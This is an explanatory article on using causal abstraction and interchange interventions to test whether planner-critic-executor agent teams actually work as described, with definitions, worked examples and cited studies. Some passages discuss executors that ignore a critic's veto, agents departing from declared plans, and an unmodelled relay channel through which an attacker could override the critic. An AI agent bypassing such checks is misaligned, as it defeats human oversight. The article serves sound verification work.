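# Using causal abstraction to check whether a multi-agent AI system works as its designers describe

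## What is being checked when a multi-component AI system is described?

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal account of a complicated system is true of that system. It grew out of work on causal modelling in the late 2010s, and since 2020 researchers have applied it mostly to single neural networks. It can also apply to multi-agent systems, in which several AI components with different jobs pass work to one another. Designers tend to explain such a system in a sentence or two, such as "the planner proposes, the critic vetoes". Causal abstraction offers a way to check whether the running system works like that.

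### Systems built from roles

The components are usually calls to a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. *Control-Data Flow Separation* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which an ordinary program, the controller, keeps the state of the task. At each step, the controller picks an agent, assembles the text that agent will see, sends it to the model and interprets the reply. It may then add the reply to the record, call another agent or stop. An agent's role, such as planner or critic, comes mostly from its prompt, the standing instructions that the controller gives the model, so every agent can use the same model.

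The role names come from human jobs and create expectations about what each component does. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists leaders that divide and assign a task, workers that carry out the parts, and critics that provide "checks and balances" by looking after quality. Actual prompts can differ from these descriptions. In the debate system in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), the critic is instructed to point out the flaws in an opponent's answer, write a better one, and output only the better one, which makes it closer to a second author than to a reviewer with a veto.

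The designer's sentence needs a more exact form before anyone can test it. Here, "description" means the designer's account written as a small causal model.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from the values of others. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the small example of a room with a window and two light bulbs. Each bulb is on or off, and the room is light if either bulb is on or daylight comes in.

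An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding the rule that normally determines it, and lets everything downstream respond. Suppose one switch controls both bulbs in a room. Unscrewing the first bulb sets it to "off" regardless of the switch, which is different from just observing that it is off. At night, the room is dark whenever the first bulb is off, so someone with only the records might conclude that the first bulb lights the room by itself. But if someone unscrews that bulb while the switch is on, the second bulb keeps the room light. The records were accurate, but they contained no case in which the two bulbs differed.

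One system can have several causal models at different levels of detail. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) mention that human behaviour can be explained by neurons firing or by beliefs and desires. They also work through an election with 99 voters, who can be modelled individually or as three blocs. The detailed model is the low-level model, and the simpler one, meant to summarise it, is the high-level model.

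For a multi-agent system, the designers' description is the high-level model. The low-level model has a variable for every message, tool result, memory entry and routing decision, and the trace is the full record of these for one run. (An even lower-level model could include the numbers inside each model call.) The check also needs a rule for which low-level states count as which high-level value. For example, a critic agent may write three paragraphs of reservations, and the rule must determine whether they count as a veto.

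### The planner, the critic and the executor

Take a team of three agents whose tasks are either ordinary or risky. The designer's description has four variables.

| Variable | Values | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Task | ordinary, risky | comes from the user |
| Plan | acceptable, unacceptable | acceptable if the task is ordinary, unacceptable if it is risky |
| Verdict | approve, reject | approve exactly when the plan is acceptable |
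| Outcome | run, halt | run exactly when the verdict is approve |

The planner is deliberately crude, because a planner that never wrote a bad plan would leave the critic nothing to do.

We code ordinary, acceptable, approve and run as 1, and their opposites as 0. With T, P, V and O for the task, plan, verdict and outcome, the rules become P = T, V = P and O = V. Four two-valued variables have sixteen possible combinations, but a system that follows these rules undisturbed produces only 1111 and 0000. The outcome matches the verdict on every undisturbed run, but it also matches the plan and the task. As with the light switch, these runs therefore fit "the executor obeys the critic" no better than "the executor looks at the task and ignores the other agents".

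The description makes sharper predictions about interventions. Setting the verdict to "reject" on an ordinary task should make the executor halt even though the plan is fine. Setting it to "approve" on a risky task should make the executor run a plan that it ought not to run. Because the executor's rule mentions only the verdict, the description also predicts that once the verdict is fixed, changing the plan from acceptable to unacceptable will not affect whether the executor acts.

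The team could be built in two ways, both of which give the executor the plan and the critic's verdict. In one, the executor follows the verdict. In the other, it ignores the verdict, reads the plan itself, and runs the plan if it is acceptable.

| Situation | Executor obeys the verdict | Executor judges the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task, undisturbed | runs | runs |
| Risky task, undisturbed | halts | halts |
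| Ordinary task, verdict set to reject | halts | runs |
| Risky task, verdict set to approve | runs | halts |

The two systems give the same answers on every task, but only one of them uses its critic. The description is false of the other, even though that system is not obviously worse and would be safer if the critic broke down and approved everything. This matters when someone relies on the description. If an operator found the critic too lenient and tightened its prompt, the change would affect only the system that uses its critic. Likewise, a human reviewer who replaced the critic would have a veto only in that system.

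### Why prompts, scores and transcripts are weak evidence

Reading the prompts and the wiring is the easiest check, and sometimes it is enough to refute a description. In logged runs that *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reproduces, an agent labelled "Critic" received only the original question, so it had no other agent's work to criticise. When an agent does receive another's message, the wiring shows only that the message could affect what the agent does. The two executors above have identical wiring, so the wiring cannot distinguish them.

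They could also have the same prompt, "run the plan only if the critic approves". A prompt is an input to the model, and how the model responds to it is what needs checking. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents enough evidence to answer a question and then added a message from another agent. In 2,667 cases the receiving agent could answer correctly alone, and the message made it answer wrongly in 297 of them. Explicitly instructing the agent to put the evidence first did not reduce the effect. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) lists departure from the declared plan during execution as one way planner-executor systems fail.

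Scoring final answers is a worse way to answer this question, because the score leaves out everything that happens between task and outcome. Researchers first met this problem in single networks. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) trained several networks that passed a demanding test of reasoning about negation. They still called the result weak evidence about how the networks did it, because success on such a test has no formal link to any particular internal structure. The Stanford AI Lab adds, in an overview of this research, that a network can answer every test item correctly and still respond to interventions in ways its high-level model does not predict.

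Agent teams show the same gap. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied a reasoner that passes its rationale to a verifier. They held the evidence and proposed answer fixed and replaced one key fact in the rationale, such as a name or a date, with a wrong one. On 100 questions from the HotpotQA dataset, answer accuracy stayed at 68%, but the share of answers the verifier judged supported fell from 100% to 66%. Someone who measured only accuracy would have concluded that the rationale had no effect.

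*Beyond Final Accuracy* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for one agent to advise another on medical exam questions: sending its full written reasoning, or passing on its internal numerical states. Estimated accuracy was almost the same, at 70.9% with written reasoning and 71.1% with internal states, but the receiver was far more easily swayed by written reasoning. With written reasoning, it fixed 80% of its wrong answers when its peer was right and kept only 42% of its right answers when its peer was wrong. With internal states, it fixed 54% and kept 72%.

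Scoring the critic by itself doesn't help much either, because its accuracy measures how well it judges a plan, not whether its verdict has any effect. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports that a critic that predicts failures accurately may still make results worse when it interrupts, and that the effect depends mainly on the agent it interrupts.

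Transcripts show the verdict arriving before the outcome, but that order doesn't establish that the verdict affected the outcome. The two executors above produce the same transcript on undisturbed runs, and either could write "the critic has approved, so I will proceed". Gong and colleagues had annotators read the step-by-step reasoning of agents that had given up a correct answer. The agents cited the relevant evidence and then gave their peer's wrong answer, so someone skimming those transcripts for signs that the agents had consulted their evidence would have found such signs.

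*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), however, finds that agents nearly always carry out the decision they state. When two models had to mark their decision with an explicit tag, their actions contradicted it in only 0.7% and 1.8% of cases. A looser method, which extracted the decision from free text, had put the mismatch at 26.4% and 22.0%. So a clearly marked decision is a good guide to what the same agent does next, and some apparent inconsistency comes from misreading the transcript. These results don't show whether one agent's verdict governs another agent's action, and more transcripts of the same kind may not show it either. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song, 2026) finds that a model can fit the observed runs of a modular agent system accurately and still make irreducible errors about what happens under intervention.

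### Where the idea comes from

Rubenstein and colleagues argued in 2017 that a detailed causal model and a coarse one can count as models of the same system only if they agree about the effects of interventions. Their example of a coarse variable that fails is total cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a cause of heart disease. Some diet experiments found that raising it increased the risk, and others found that raising it reduced the risk. Total cholesterol combines a harmful kind and a protective kind, so two diets can raise it by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart. This makes it a bad variable for a causal model, even though it can be measured accurately. "Verdict" could fail in the same way if an executor obeyed a flat refusal but ignored a polite objection that the designer also counts as a rejection.

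Beckers and Halpern thought the 2017 definition was too broad because it could match models that differ in ways people would care about, so they tightened it in steps. The strictest version, constructive abstraction, requires each high-level variable to correspond to its own separate group of low-level variables. They expected this version to be the most useful in practice.

The application to neural networks began with the 2020 study of negation. Geiger and colleagues took internal states that the language model BERT produced on one sentence pair, inserted them while it processed another, and compared the result with what a simple algorithm predicted. In about 7 million such swaps, they found agreement on several subsets of their 2,678 examples, the largest containing 98, and they claimed only a partial match. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*,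 then tied the procedure to constructive abstraction. They also built a small network in which a probe, a classifier trained to read information off internal states, finds information that the network by construction never uses. Similarly, the transcript of a multi-agent system can contain a verdict that the other agents ignore.

By 2023 causal abstraction had been proposed as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms networks carry out. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, wanted it to guard against "just-so" stories, which sound right but have no connection with what happens inside the model. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) still judges an explanation of a network by the theory's core condition, which is that intervening and then summarising gives the same result as summarising and then intervening.

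Nearly all of this work concerns single networks. For agent teams, *Local Causal Reasoning in Multiagent Systems*, by Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym, develops a logic in which an agent's change of policy counts as an intervention on the rule that agent controls, and applies it on paper to a language-model workflow. The paper provides a formal language for stating causal claims about agent teams, but does not include experiments on a running team.

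### What access to the internals leaves open

One argument for giving outsiders access to a model's internals is that they could check how it works rather than having to trust its outputs. The argument is strong for a single network because, as Geiger and colleagues pointed out in 2023, researchers can measure and change every part of the network exactly, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy.

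In a multi-agent system, whether the executor obeys the critic depends on the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and also on the prompts, the controller's code and whatever is in memory. The two systems in the example could run on the same model and differ only in how the controller lays out the executor's input. Their weights would then be identical, so inspecting the weights alone could not reveal which system has a working veto. Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht (2025), in *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, argue more generally that failures of agent teams come from the flow of information between agents, and that examining the agents one by one will not explain the failures.

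*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) provides some experimental support. In the experiment, copies of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, decided whether to dismiss or escalate security alerts. For two nearly identical alerts, a lone agent's probability of dismissal differed by 0.043. In groups of twelve, with no adversary present, the gap was 0.28 and in the opposite direction. The setting is narrow. The prompt rewarded agents for matching each other, the lone agent's preference depended on which option the prompt named first, and the gap almost vanished once agents could see one another's reasons. Still, the lone agent's answers were not enough to predict the group's behaviour.

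Intervening inside one model solves the problem only if the experimenter also reruns the later steps. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that when one agent acts differently, the history on which all later decisions depend also changes, so an experimenter who alters one internal state and looks only at the next output may miss the effect on the system.

A team can still be inspected. The weights, the prompts, the controller's code, the starting contents of memory, the inputs and the random draws made when models sample their words determine what the team does. But someone who has all of these has every low-level fact, as the owner of a single network does, and still has no assurance that the critic has a veto.

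## When does a simple causal model truly describe a complex one?

A simple causal model is true of a complicated system if interventions have matching effects in both. Defining this precisely requires two maps. The state map, τ (tau), converts a complete state of the low-level model into the matching state of the high-level model. For a team of agents, a complete low-level state is everything in the trace of a run. The intervention map, ω (omega), converts an intervention on the low-level model into the corresponding high-level intervention.

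Let L(i) be the state that the low-level model reaches under an intervention i, where i can include the choice of input. Let H(j) be the state that the high-level model reaches under an intervention j. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one if

τ(L(i)) = H(ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω translates. On the left, someone intervenes on the detailed system, lets it run and translates the result. On the right, they translate the intervention first and then apply it to the simple model. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, picture these as two diagonal routes up from the low level, which must always arrive at the same high-level state.

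The equation follows the 2025 journal version of Geiger and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction*, which lists applications of the theory to weather, brains, batteries, epidemics and neural networks. Agent teams are not on the list, but the definition covers any system that someone can write as a causal model.

### Matching the description to the team

Here is the planner, critic and executor example again, with a little more of the detail of a running team. Each request is ordinary, dangerous or costly, and the planner writes a plan of the same kind. The critic gives each plan one pass-or-fail mark for safety and another for cost. The controller copies both marks into a relay message. The executor reads that message and calls its tool only if both marks in it are passes.

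| Variable in the description | Part of the running team | Value map |
|---|---|---|
| Task | user's request | dangerous and costly requests count as risky |
| Plan | text of the plan | dangerous and costly plans count as unacceptable |
| Verdict | safety mark and cost mark | two passes count as approve, anything else as reject |
| Outcome | executor's action | a tool call counts as run, anything else as halt |
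| (left out) | relay message | none |

The table is a variable alignment. It divides the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, with one non-empty group for each high-level variable and one further group, possibly empty, for the variables that the description leaves out. It also gives each high-level variable a value map, whose outputs must include every value of that variable. Choosing the groups and value maps for real agents is a separate problem.

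Both translations follow from the table. τ applies all the value maps at once, and ω applies them to an intervention that sets every variable in one or more groups. An intervention that sets only part of a group has no translation in this version of the theory. For example, setting the safety mark to "pass" doesn't settle the verdict, because the cost mark could still be a fail. Similarly, in the election with 99 voters, making one voter vote yes leaves the total for that voter's bloc anywhere between 1 and 33.

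A description is a constructive abstraction of the system if it is an exact transformation under the τ and ω that come from a variable alignment. We can check one case by giving the team an ordinary request and setting the marks to "fail" for safety and "pass" for cost. The executor finds a fail in the relay message and does nothing, and the value maps translate the resulting state into "ordinary, acceptable, reject, halt". If we instead translate the intervention first, it becomes "set the verdict to reject", and the description's rules give the same state. An executor that ignored the marks and judged the plan for itself would have called its tool. The system's translated state would then have ended in "run", and one such mismatch is enough to rule out an exact transformation.

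Three different pairs of marks count as "reject", and the equation has to hold for each of them. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) notes, more generally, that many low-level interventions can realise one high-level intervention. It also requires the two causal models to match for every setting of the outside factors. For an agent team, these would include the random draws the language models make when sampling words, so a description that was right only on average would fail.

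### Dropping variables, merging variables and merging values

Geiger and colleagues show that every variable alignment breaks down into three operations, which they call marginalization, variable merge and value merge.

Dropping a variable from the model connects its causes directly to its effects. If the relay message is dropped, for example, the executor's rule refers to the critic's marks instead. The shorter model still gives the correct result for every intervention on the remaining variables.

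Merging variables turns the two marks into one variable with four values: pass-pass, pass-fail, fail-pass and fail-fail. This loses no information about the marks, but merging can create a causal loop. Suppose the critic comments on a plan, the planner revises it and the critic comments again. If a designer merges both comments into one verdict, the verdict and the revised plan each depend on the other. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, rule out groupings that create such loops. Geiger and colleagues allow them, and give a high-level model of a sorting algorithm that contains one.

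Merging values reduces the four to two, approve and reject. A description can go wrong most easily at this step, because it treats different states as interchangeable. Xia and Bareinboim illustrate the step with a study of restaurant meals and body mass. They group a dish's carbohydrate, fat and protein into one variable, then count two dishes as equal if they have the same calories, at 4 per gram of carbohydrate or protein and 9 per gram of fat. By that rule, 9 grams of carbohydrate equal 4 grams of fat. The merged variable is valid as a cause of body mass only if those two amounts have the same effect on it.

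### A network that finds the larger of two numbers

Geiger and colleagues apply all three operations to a tiny neural network that takes two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs the larger. It has three internal units. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others alone:

- Y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- Y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- Y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The output is Z = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃). For the inputs 3 and 1, the units hold 2, 0 and 4, so the output is 3. The output is always the larger input, because Y₁ + Y₂ is the difference between the inputs, Y₃ is their sum, and adding the difference to the sum gives twice the larger input.

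The first step drops Y₃. Since both inputs are positive, Y₃ is their sum, so the output rule becomes Z = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + x₁ + x₂). The second step merges Y₁ and Y₂ into one variable, Y*, whose value is the pair. Both steps are exact. For example, if someone sets the pair to (5, 0) while the inputs are 3 and 1, the original network and the simplified model both output ½(5 + 0 + 4) = 4.5.

Finally, they reduce Y* to two values, 1 if Y₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. (The paper's printed condition is "at least zero", but ReLU never outputs a negative number, so every case would get the value 1.) The new model compares the two inputs, then outputs x₁ if x₁ is larger and x₂ otherwise, which is how a person might describe the network.

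Geiger and colleagues present this last model as a constructive abstraction too, but it is exact only for interventions on the inputs. If we again set the pair to (5, 0) with inputs 3 and 1, the network still outputs 4.5. In the high-level model, the intervention translates to Y* = 1, so the model outputs x₁ = 3. The outputs differ because the network's output depends on the size of the difference, while the value map keeps only which input was larger. "Compare, then choose" therefore gives the right answer for every pair of inputs but incorrectly describes how the network computes it.

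### When merging values cannot work

An earlier version of the same paper, by Geiger and colleagues, has a smaller example in which no high-level rule would work. Someone could suspect that the rule for the maximum network was just badly chosen, but that can't explain the failure here. A variable X is 0 or 1, and a variable Y equals X + 2. Geiger and colleagues merge both values of X into one. Setting X to 0 makes Y equal 2, and setting X to 1 makes Y equal 3, but both interventions now translate to the same high-level intervention. A high-level model can give only one answer for that intervention, so it must be wrong about at least one of the two original cases.

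The same thing happens to the team if the executor treats the cost mark as advice, halting when the safety mark is a fail but calling its tool when only the cost mark is a fail. On an ordinary request, setting the safety mark to fail and the cost mark to pass makes the executor halt, while setting them the other way round makes it call its tool. Both count as "set the verdict to reject", with the same task and the same plan, so no rule for the outcome can make the description correct. The designer has to change the value maps. One option is to give the verdict a third value, "approve with a complaint about cost". The plan and the task then each need a third value too, "costly", because dangerous and costly plans now lead to different verdicts. The designer could instead count a cost complaint as approval, but would then have to count costly plans as acceptable and costly requests as ordinary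 to keep the earlier rules correct.

Total cholesterol fails for the same reason, since equal totals can have different effects. Beckers and Halpern's voting blocs work because the result depends only on how many people vote yes. They would fail if one voter had a casting vote.

The values in a causal model can also be too fine-grained. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that a crimson target caused the peck is misleading, because a scarlet one would have done the same. A description that separated polite rejections from curt ones would have this defect if the executor halted after both. It would correctly predict the result of every intervention but wrongly suggest that the tone of a rejection affects whether the executor halts.

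### Why the definition became stricter

Rubenstein and colleagues introduced exact transformation in 2017. Their definition compares probability distributions over states and lets the modeller choose ω separately from τ. Beckers and Halpern showed that unrelated models can satisfy it. In one example, two such models each have a single possible input and no interventions except doing nothing. If τ sends every state of one model to the only state that the other ever reaches, each model is an exact transformation of the other. A tester would be in the same position after running a team once, on one ordinary task, with a value map that labelled everything "approve" and "run". Beckers and Halpern's first repair, uniform transformation, requires the match to be possible for every probability distribution over the inputs.

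That still left too much freedom in choosing ω. In one of their models, X₁ determines X₂. In another, the two variables are unrelated. If the only allowed intervention in the first model is to set X₁, and the only one in the second is to set both variables to the same value, then an ω that pairs these interventions makes each model a uniform transformation of the other. In a multi-agent system, X₁ could be a critic's verdict and X₂ the outcome. A test harness that changed the verdict to "reject" and also cancelled the executor's tool call would make any critic appear to have a veto.

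Another example adds a high-level variable with no counterpart in the low-level model. The variable acts as a switch that is always on, so the high-level model can contain arbitrary rules for what happens when it is off. A description of an agent team could include an "emergency stop" of this kind, and no run would contradict it.

Their next notion, abstraction, closes both gaps. It requires that every high-level state correspond to some low-level state and that τ determine ω. To translate a low-level intervention, they find the high-level states it leaves possible. If these are exactly the states in which certain variables have certain values, the intervention translates to setting those variables to those values. If every high-level state remains possible, it translates to doing nothing.

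Strong abstraction then requires the models to agree on all interventions that have a translation, and every high-level intervention to have a low-level counterpart. This can be too strict. Beckers and Halpern describe a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, with one high-level variable for the number of black pixels in the upper half and another for the number in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so setting one count can restrict the other. Beckers and colleagues give an example from physics, where it is unclear what it would mean to change a gas's temperature while holding its pressure and volume constant.

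Constructive abstraction also requires a separate group of low-level variables for each high-level variable. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that strong abstraction implies this under minor technical conditions, but did not prove it. With separate groups, an experimenter can change the critic's marks without also changing the variables that represent the plan. The description's claim about the verdict requires that the marks can be changed independently in this way.

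The 2018 and 2025 definitions differ in how they treat variables that a description leaves out. Under the 2018 definition, overwriting the relay message translates to doing nothing, because the message belongs to no high-level variable, so it should make no difference at the high level. But if someone overwrites the message with two fails, the executor halts on a plan that the critic approved, so the description is not a constructive abstraction of this team. Geiger and colleagues' 2025 definition gives such an intervention no translation, and the same description fits exactly. A description can therefore meet the 2025 definition while omitting a channel through which someone could override the critic. A tester who wants the check to cover omitted variables needs to use the stricter 2018 definition or include the relay message in the description.

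### A relative in program analysis

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, is a way to prove things about a program without running it on every input. For example, an analyser might replace each number with its sign and work out that a positive number times a negative one is always negative. Geiger and colleagues describe abstract interpretation as a special case of constructive abstraction, in which the models have no loops and each high-level variable corresponds to one low-level variable. The value map turns 3 into "positive", and a map in the other direction turns "positive" into the set of all positive numbers. These maps form a Galois connection, which means that a set of numbers lies inside the set for a label exactly when that label is at least as general as the one the set maps to.

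In practice the match is looser, because program analysis usually requires less than equality. *Abstract Interpretation in Formal Argumentation* (2020) defines abstract interpretation by its soundness, meaning that if the simplified program has a property, the real one is guaranteed to have it. For example, a positive number plus a negative one could have any sign, so an analyser that reports "any sign" is sound but has lost information. Descriptions of agent teams could be sound in this sense too. "After a rejection, the executor halts or asks the user" is true of an executor that always halts. This description is weaker than the rule O = V, but it might be enough for some safety purposes.

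### Abstraction as a relation between queries

By 2026 there were many overlapping definitions of causal abstraction, with no agreement on which suits which situation. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) brings them together using category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine. It treats a causal model as a diagram of connected processes, one for each rule. A query is a larger process built from the diagram, such as one that takes a request and a chosen verdict and returns the outcome. For each query, the consistency condition requires that translating the low-level inputs and running the high-level query give the same result as running the low-level query and translating its output. Category theorists call a family of translations with this property a natural transformation.

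In this form, several older definitions differ mainly in which queries they cover and in which direction the queries translate. An upward abstraction starts from specific low-level interventions, such as setting the marks to fail-pass, and finds the high-level intervention for each. A downward abstraction starts from a high-level query that doesn't specify a value, such as "set the verdict", and assigns it one low-level query, such as "set both marks". Authors usually present constructive abstraction in the upward form, but Lorenz and Tull argue that the downward form is more fundamental and derive the upward form from it.

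Abstractions of either kind can also be chained. If the messages in a team exactly summarised the numbers inside each model call, and the description exactly summarised the messages, then the description would also exactly summarise the numbers. One group of researchers could then check the messages while another checked the models' internals.

Lorenz and Tull also define a stronger relation, mechanism-level abstraction, in which each high-level rule must match the particular low-level processes that carry it out. Englberger and Dhami had independently reached a definition in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) that is equivalent once corrected. It is an open question how often ordinary examples satisfy this stronger relation.

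Interchange abstraction, the weaker relation, is more useful for testing. It covers only values that the low-level model produces on some input, which are the values that an interchange intervention inserts. Constructive abstraction also covers values that an experimenter could force on a variable but that the system would never produce. In the team, no request leads to a plan that is both dangerous and costly, so the critic never gives two fails. Suppose the executor would treat two fails as a garbled message and call its tool anyway. The description is then not a constructive abstraction, because under the description, forcing two fails should make the executor halt. It can still be an interchange abstraction, since the critic never produces that combination.

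This gap matters if an attacker or a faulty tool can put text in the executor's input, because the weaker relation then doesn't cover everything that will happen on those requests. It does cover everything if only the critic can write there.

The "compare, then choose" account of the maximum network fails even the weaker relation. When the network runs on 1 and 4, its first two units hold 0 and 3. If we set those units to the same values during a run on 3 and 1, the output is ½(0 + 3 + 4) = 3.5. In the high-level model, the matching change sets the comparison to "the second input is larger", so the model outputs the second input, which is 1.

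## How does an interchange intervention test a description?

The last calculation for the maximum network set two of its units to the values they hold on different inputs. This is an interchange intervention, the standard way to test causal descriptions of neural networks. Someone testing an agent team can do the same by running the team on a risky task, copying the critic's rejection, and pasting it into a run on an ordinary task. Because the rejection comes from a real run, they don't have to write a fake one and hope that it resembles a real one.

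### The procedure

The tester starts with a description and a variable alignment, then does the following.

1. Choose a variable in the description, such as the verdict, and find the part of the system that the variable alignment assigns to it.
2. Run the system on two inputs, the base and the source, and record both traces.
3. Start the base run again, and overwrite the chosen part with the value it had in the source run.
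4. Let everything downstream respond to the new value.
5. Make the same swap in the description: work out the variable's value on the source input, insert it on the base input, and follow the rules to the outcome.
6. Compare the two outcomes.

The Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores the result, and then adds the third. If the base input is 1, 3, 5 and the source input is 4, 5, 6, the stored sums should be 4 and 9. The tester copies the internal state that supposedly holds the sum from the source run into the base run. Under the hypothesis, the network should then output 9 + 5 = 14, so that output would be evidence for it. An output of 9 would mean that the copying had no effect, and 15 would suggest that the state also carries the third number.

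With step 5, the tester doesn't need to write a value map for the critic's messages, but still has to say which tasks are risky and what counts as halting. The message from the source run counts as whatever verdict the description gives for the source task. Geiger and colleagues warn that this can fail when two inputs produce the same internal state but the description gives that state two different meanings. If a critic wrote "no further comments" on both an ordinary and a risky task, the same message would have to count as both approval and rejection, and the description would be false under that variable alignment.

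Step 4 is easy in a neural network, which computes the same thing every time. Rerunning live agents from the middle of a task is harder, since their replies vary and their tools can change things outside the run.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Let S(b, s) be the system's outcome when the chosen variable takes its value from source s during a run on base b, and let D(b, s) be the outcome that the description predicts for the same swap. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which they agree:

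IIA = (number of pairs with S(b, s) = D(b, s)) ÷ (number of pairs tested)

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Ordinary accuracy on a test set is the special case of IIA in which the base and the source are always the same input. Each swap then puts back the value that was already there, so IIA is the share of inputs on which the undisturbed system gives the description's answer.

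Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difference between accuracy and IIA with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both true. With true as 1 and false as 0, its two internal units are approximately:

- H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if H₁ + H₂ is more than 1.8, and its output is correct for all four possible inputs. Suppose that, according to the description, H₁ carries the first input and H₂ the second. Take (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source, and replace H₁ in the base run with its value from the source run. Under the description, both inputs are now true, so the output should be "true". But H₁ is now 0.60 and H₂ is still 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

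The description failed this test, but it can still fit under a different variable alignment. Each unit mixes the two inputs, and rotating the pair of values by 20 degrees separates them. If the tester swaps the rotated values instead of the original ones, the description fits perfectly. Researchers can search for such rotations automatically, as in the 2023 study.

IIA also measures only the final outcome. An Alignment Forum post by Erik and co-authors, which compares several such tests, points out that a description can score 100% while containing made-up steps that never affect the output.

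### Three teams that agree on every ordinary run

The planner, critic and executor from earlier can now go through the test. The description says that the plan depends on the task, the verdict on the plan, and the outcome on the verdict. Consider three teams:

- One follows the description.
- One has an executor that ignores the verdict and judges the plan itself.
- One has a critic that judges the task and never reads the plan.

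Left undisturbed, all three run ordinary tasks and halt on risky ones.

Two kinds of task give four ordered pairs of base and source. Whether the tester swaps the plan or the verdict, the description predicts the source task's outcome. For example, if the tester puts the plan from a risky task into an ordinary run, the critic should reject it and the executor should halt. The numbers below follow from the rules of the three teams, not from running agents.

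| Variable swapped | Pairs counted | Follows the description | Executor judges the plan | Critic judges the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | all four | 4/4 | 4/4 | 2/4 |
| Plan | differing kinds only | 2/2 | 2/2 | 0/2 |
| Verdict | all four | 4/4 | 2/4 | 4/4 |
| Verdict | differing kinds only | 2/2 | 0/2 | 2/2 |

If the critic judges the task instead of the plan, a new plan can't change its verdict, so the plan swap fails. The verdict swap fails if the executor judges the plan itself, because a new verdict then can't change what the executor does.

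Combining the results of swaps for both variables would hide this difference. Both faulty teams match the description on 6 of 8 swaps, but they have different weaknesses and need different repairs. The critic that judges the task would approve a dangerous plan for an innocent request, which is the kind of error a team needs a critic to catch. Evaluators should therefore report results separately for each variable. This is already common practice for single networks. For example, *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of analysing networks, has a separate set of input pairs for each variable.

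Pairs of the same kind also inflate the score. Both matches in a score of 2/4 come from pairs on which the swap should change nothing, so the score doesn't show that the description is half right. The problem is worse when one kind of task is rare. If 95% of tasks are ordinary and the tester picks pairs at random, the two tasks differ in kind in only 9.5% of pairs (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), so an executor that never used the verdict would still score 90.5%.

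Geiger and colleagues dealt with this in their 2021 study by singling out "impactful" pairs, where the description predicts that the swap will change the output. In the table, these are the pairs whose members differ in kind. The other pairs are still worth reporting separately, because two approvals from real agents will differ in wording. If replacing one approval with another made the executor halt, the value map would have merged messages with different effects.

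### Swaps from several runs

The plan swap gave the predicted outcome for the team whose executor judges the plan, but for the wrong reason. The new plan changed the outcome directly, while the description says a plan can affect the outcome only through the critic. Distinguishing these two routes requires inserting more than one value.

To check whether the plan affects the outcome without going through the critic, the tester can insert the plan from the source run and hold the verdict at its base value. The description predicts the base outcome, because the verdict hasn't changed. Formally, this is an interchange intervention with two sources, where the base input is the source for the verdict. The rule about impactful pairs would exclude this test, since the description predicts no change. For this test, a pair is informative if the inserted plan differs in kind from the original.

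The opposite question is whether the plan has an effect through the critic. Answering it requires a recursive swap, in which the inserted value comes from a run that already contains a swap. The tester runs the base task with the source plan inserted and records the critic's verdict, then starts a new base run with its original plan and inserts only that verdict. Researchers who study neural networks call this path patching. Unlike in an ordinary verdict swap, the recorded verdict comes from a run on the base task, so only the plan could have changed it.

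Here are the results for the two pairs of differing kinds.

| Does the plan affect the outcome... | Predicted outcome | Follows the description | Executor judges the plan | Critic judges the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| by any route? (swap the plan) | source | 2/2 | 2/2 | 0/2 |
| by a route that avoids the verdict? (swap the plan, hold the verdict) | base | 2/2 | 0/2 | 2/2 |
| through the verdict? (recursive swap) | source | 2/2 | 0/2 | 0/2 |

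The recursive swap detects both faulty teams, but it takes the single swaps to show whether the critic ignores the plan or the executor ignores the critic.

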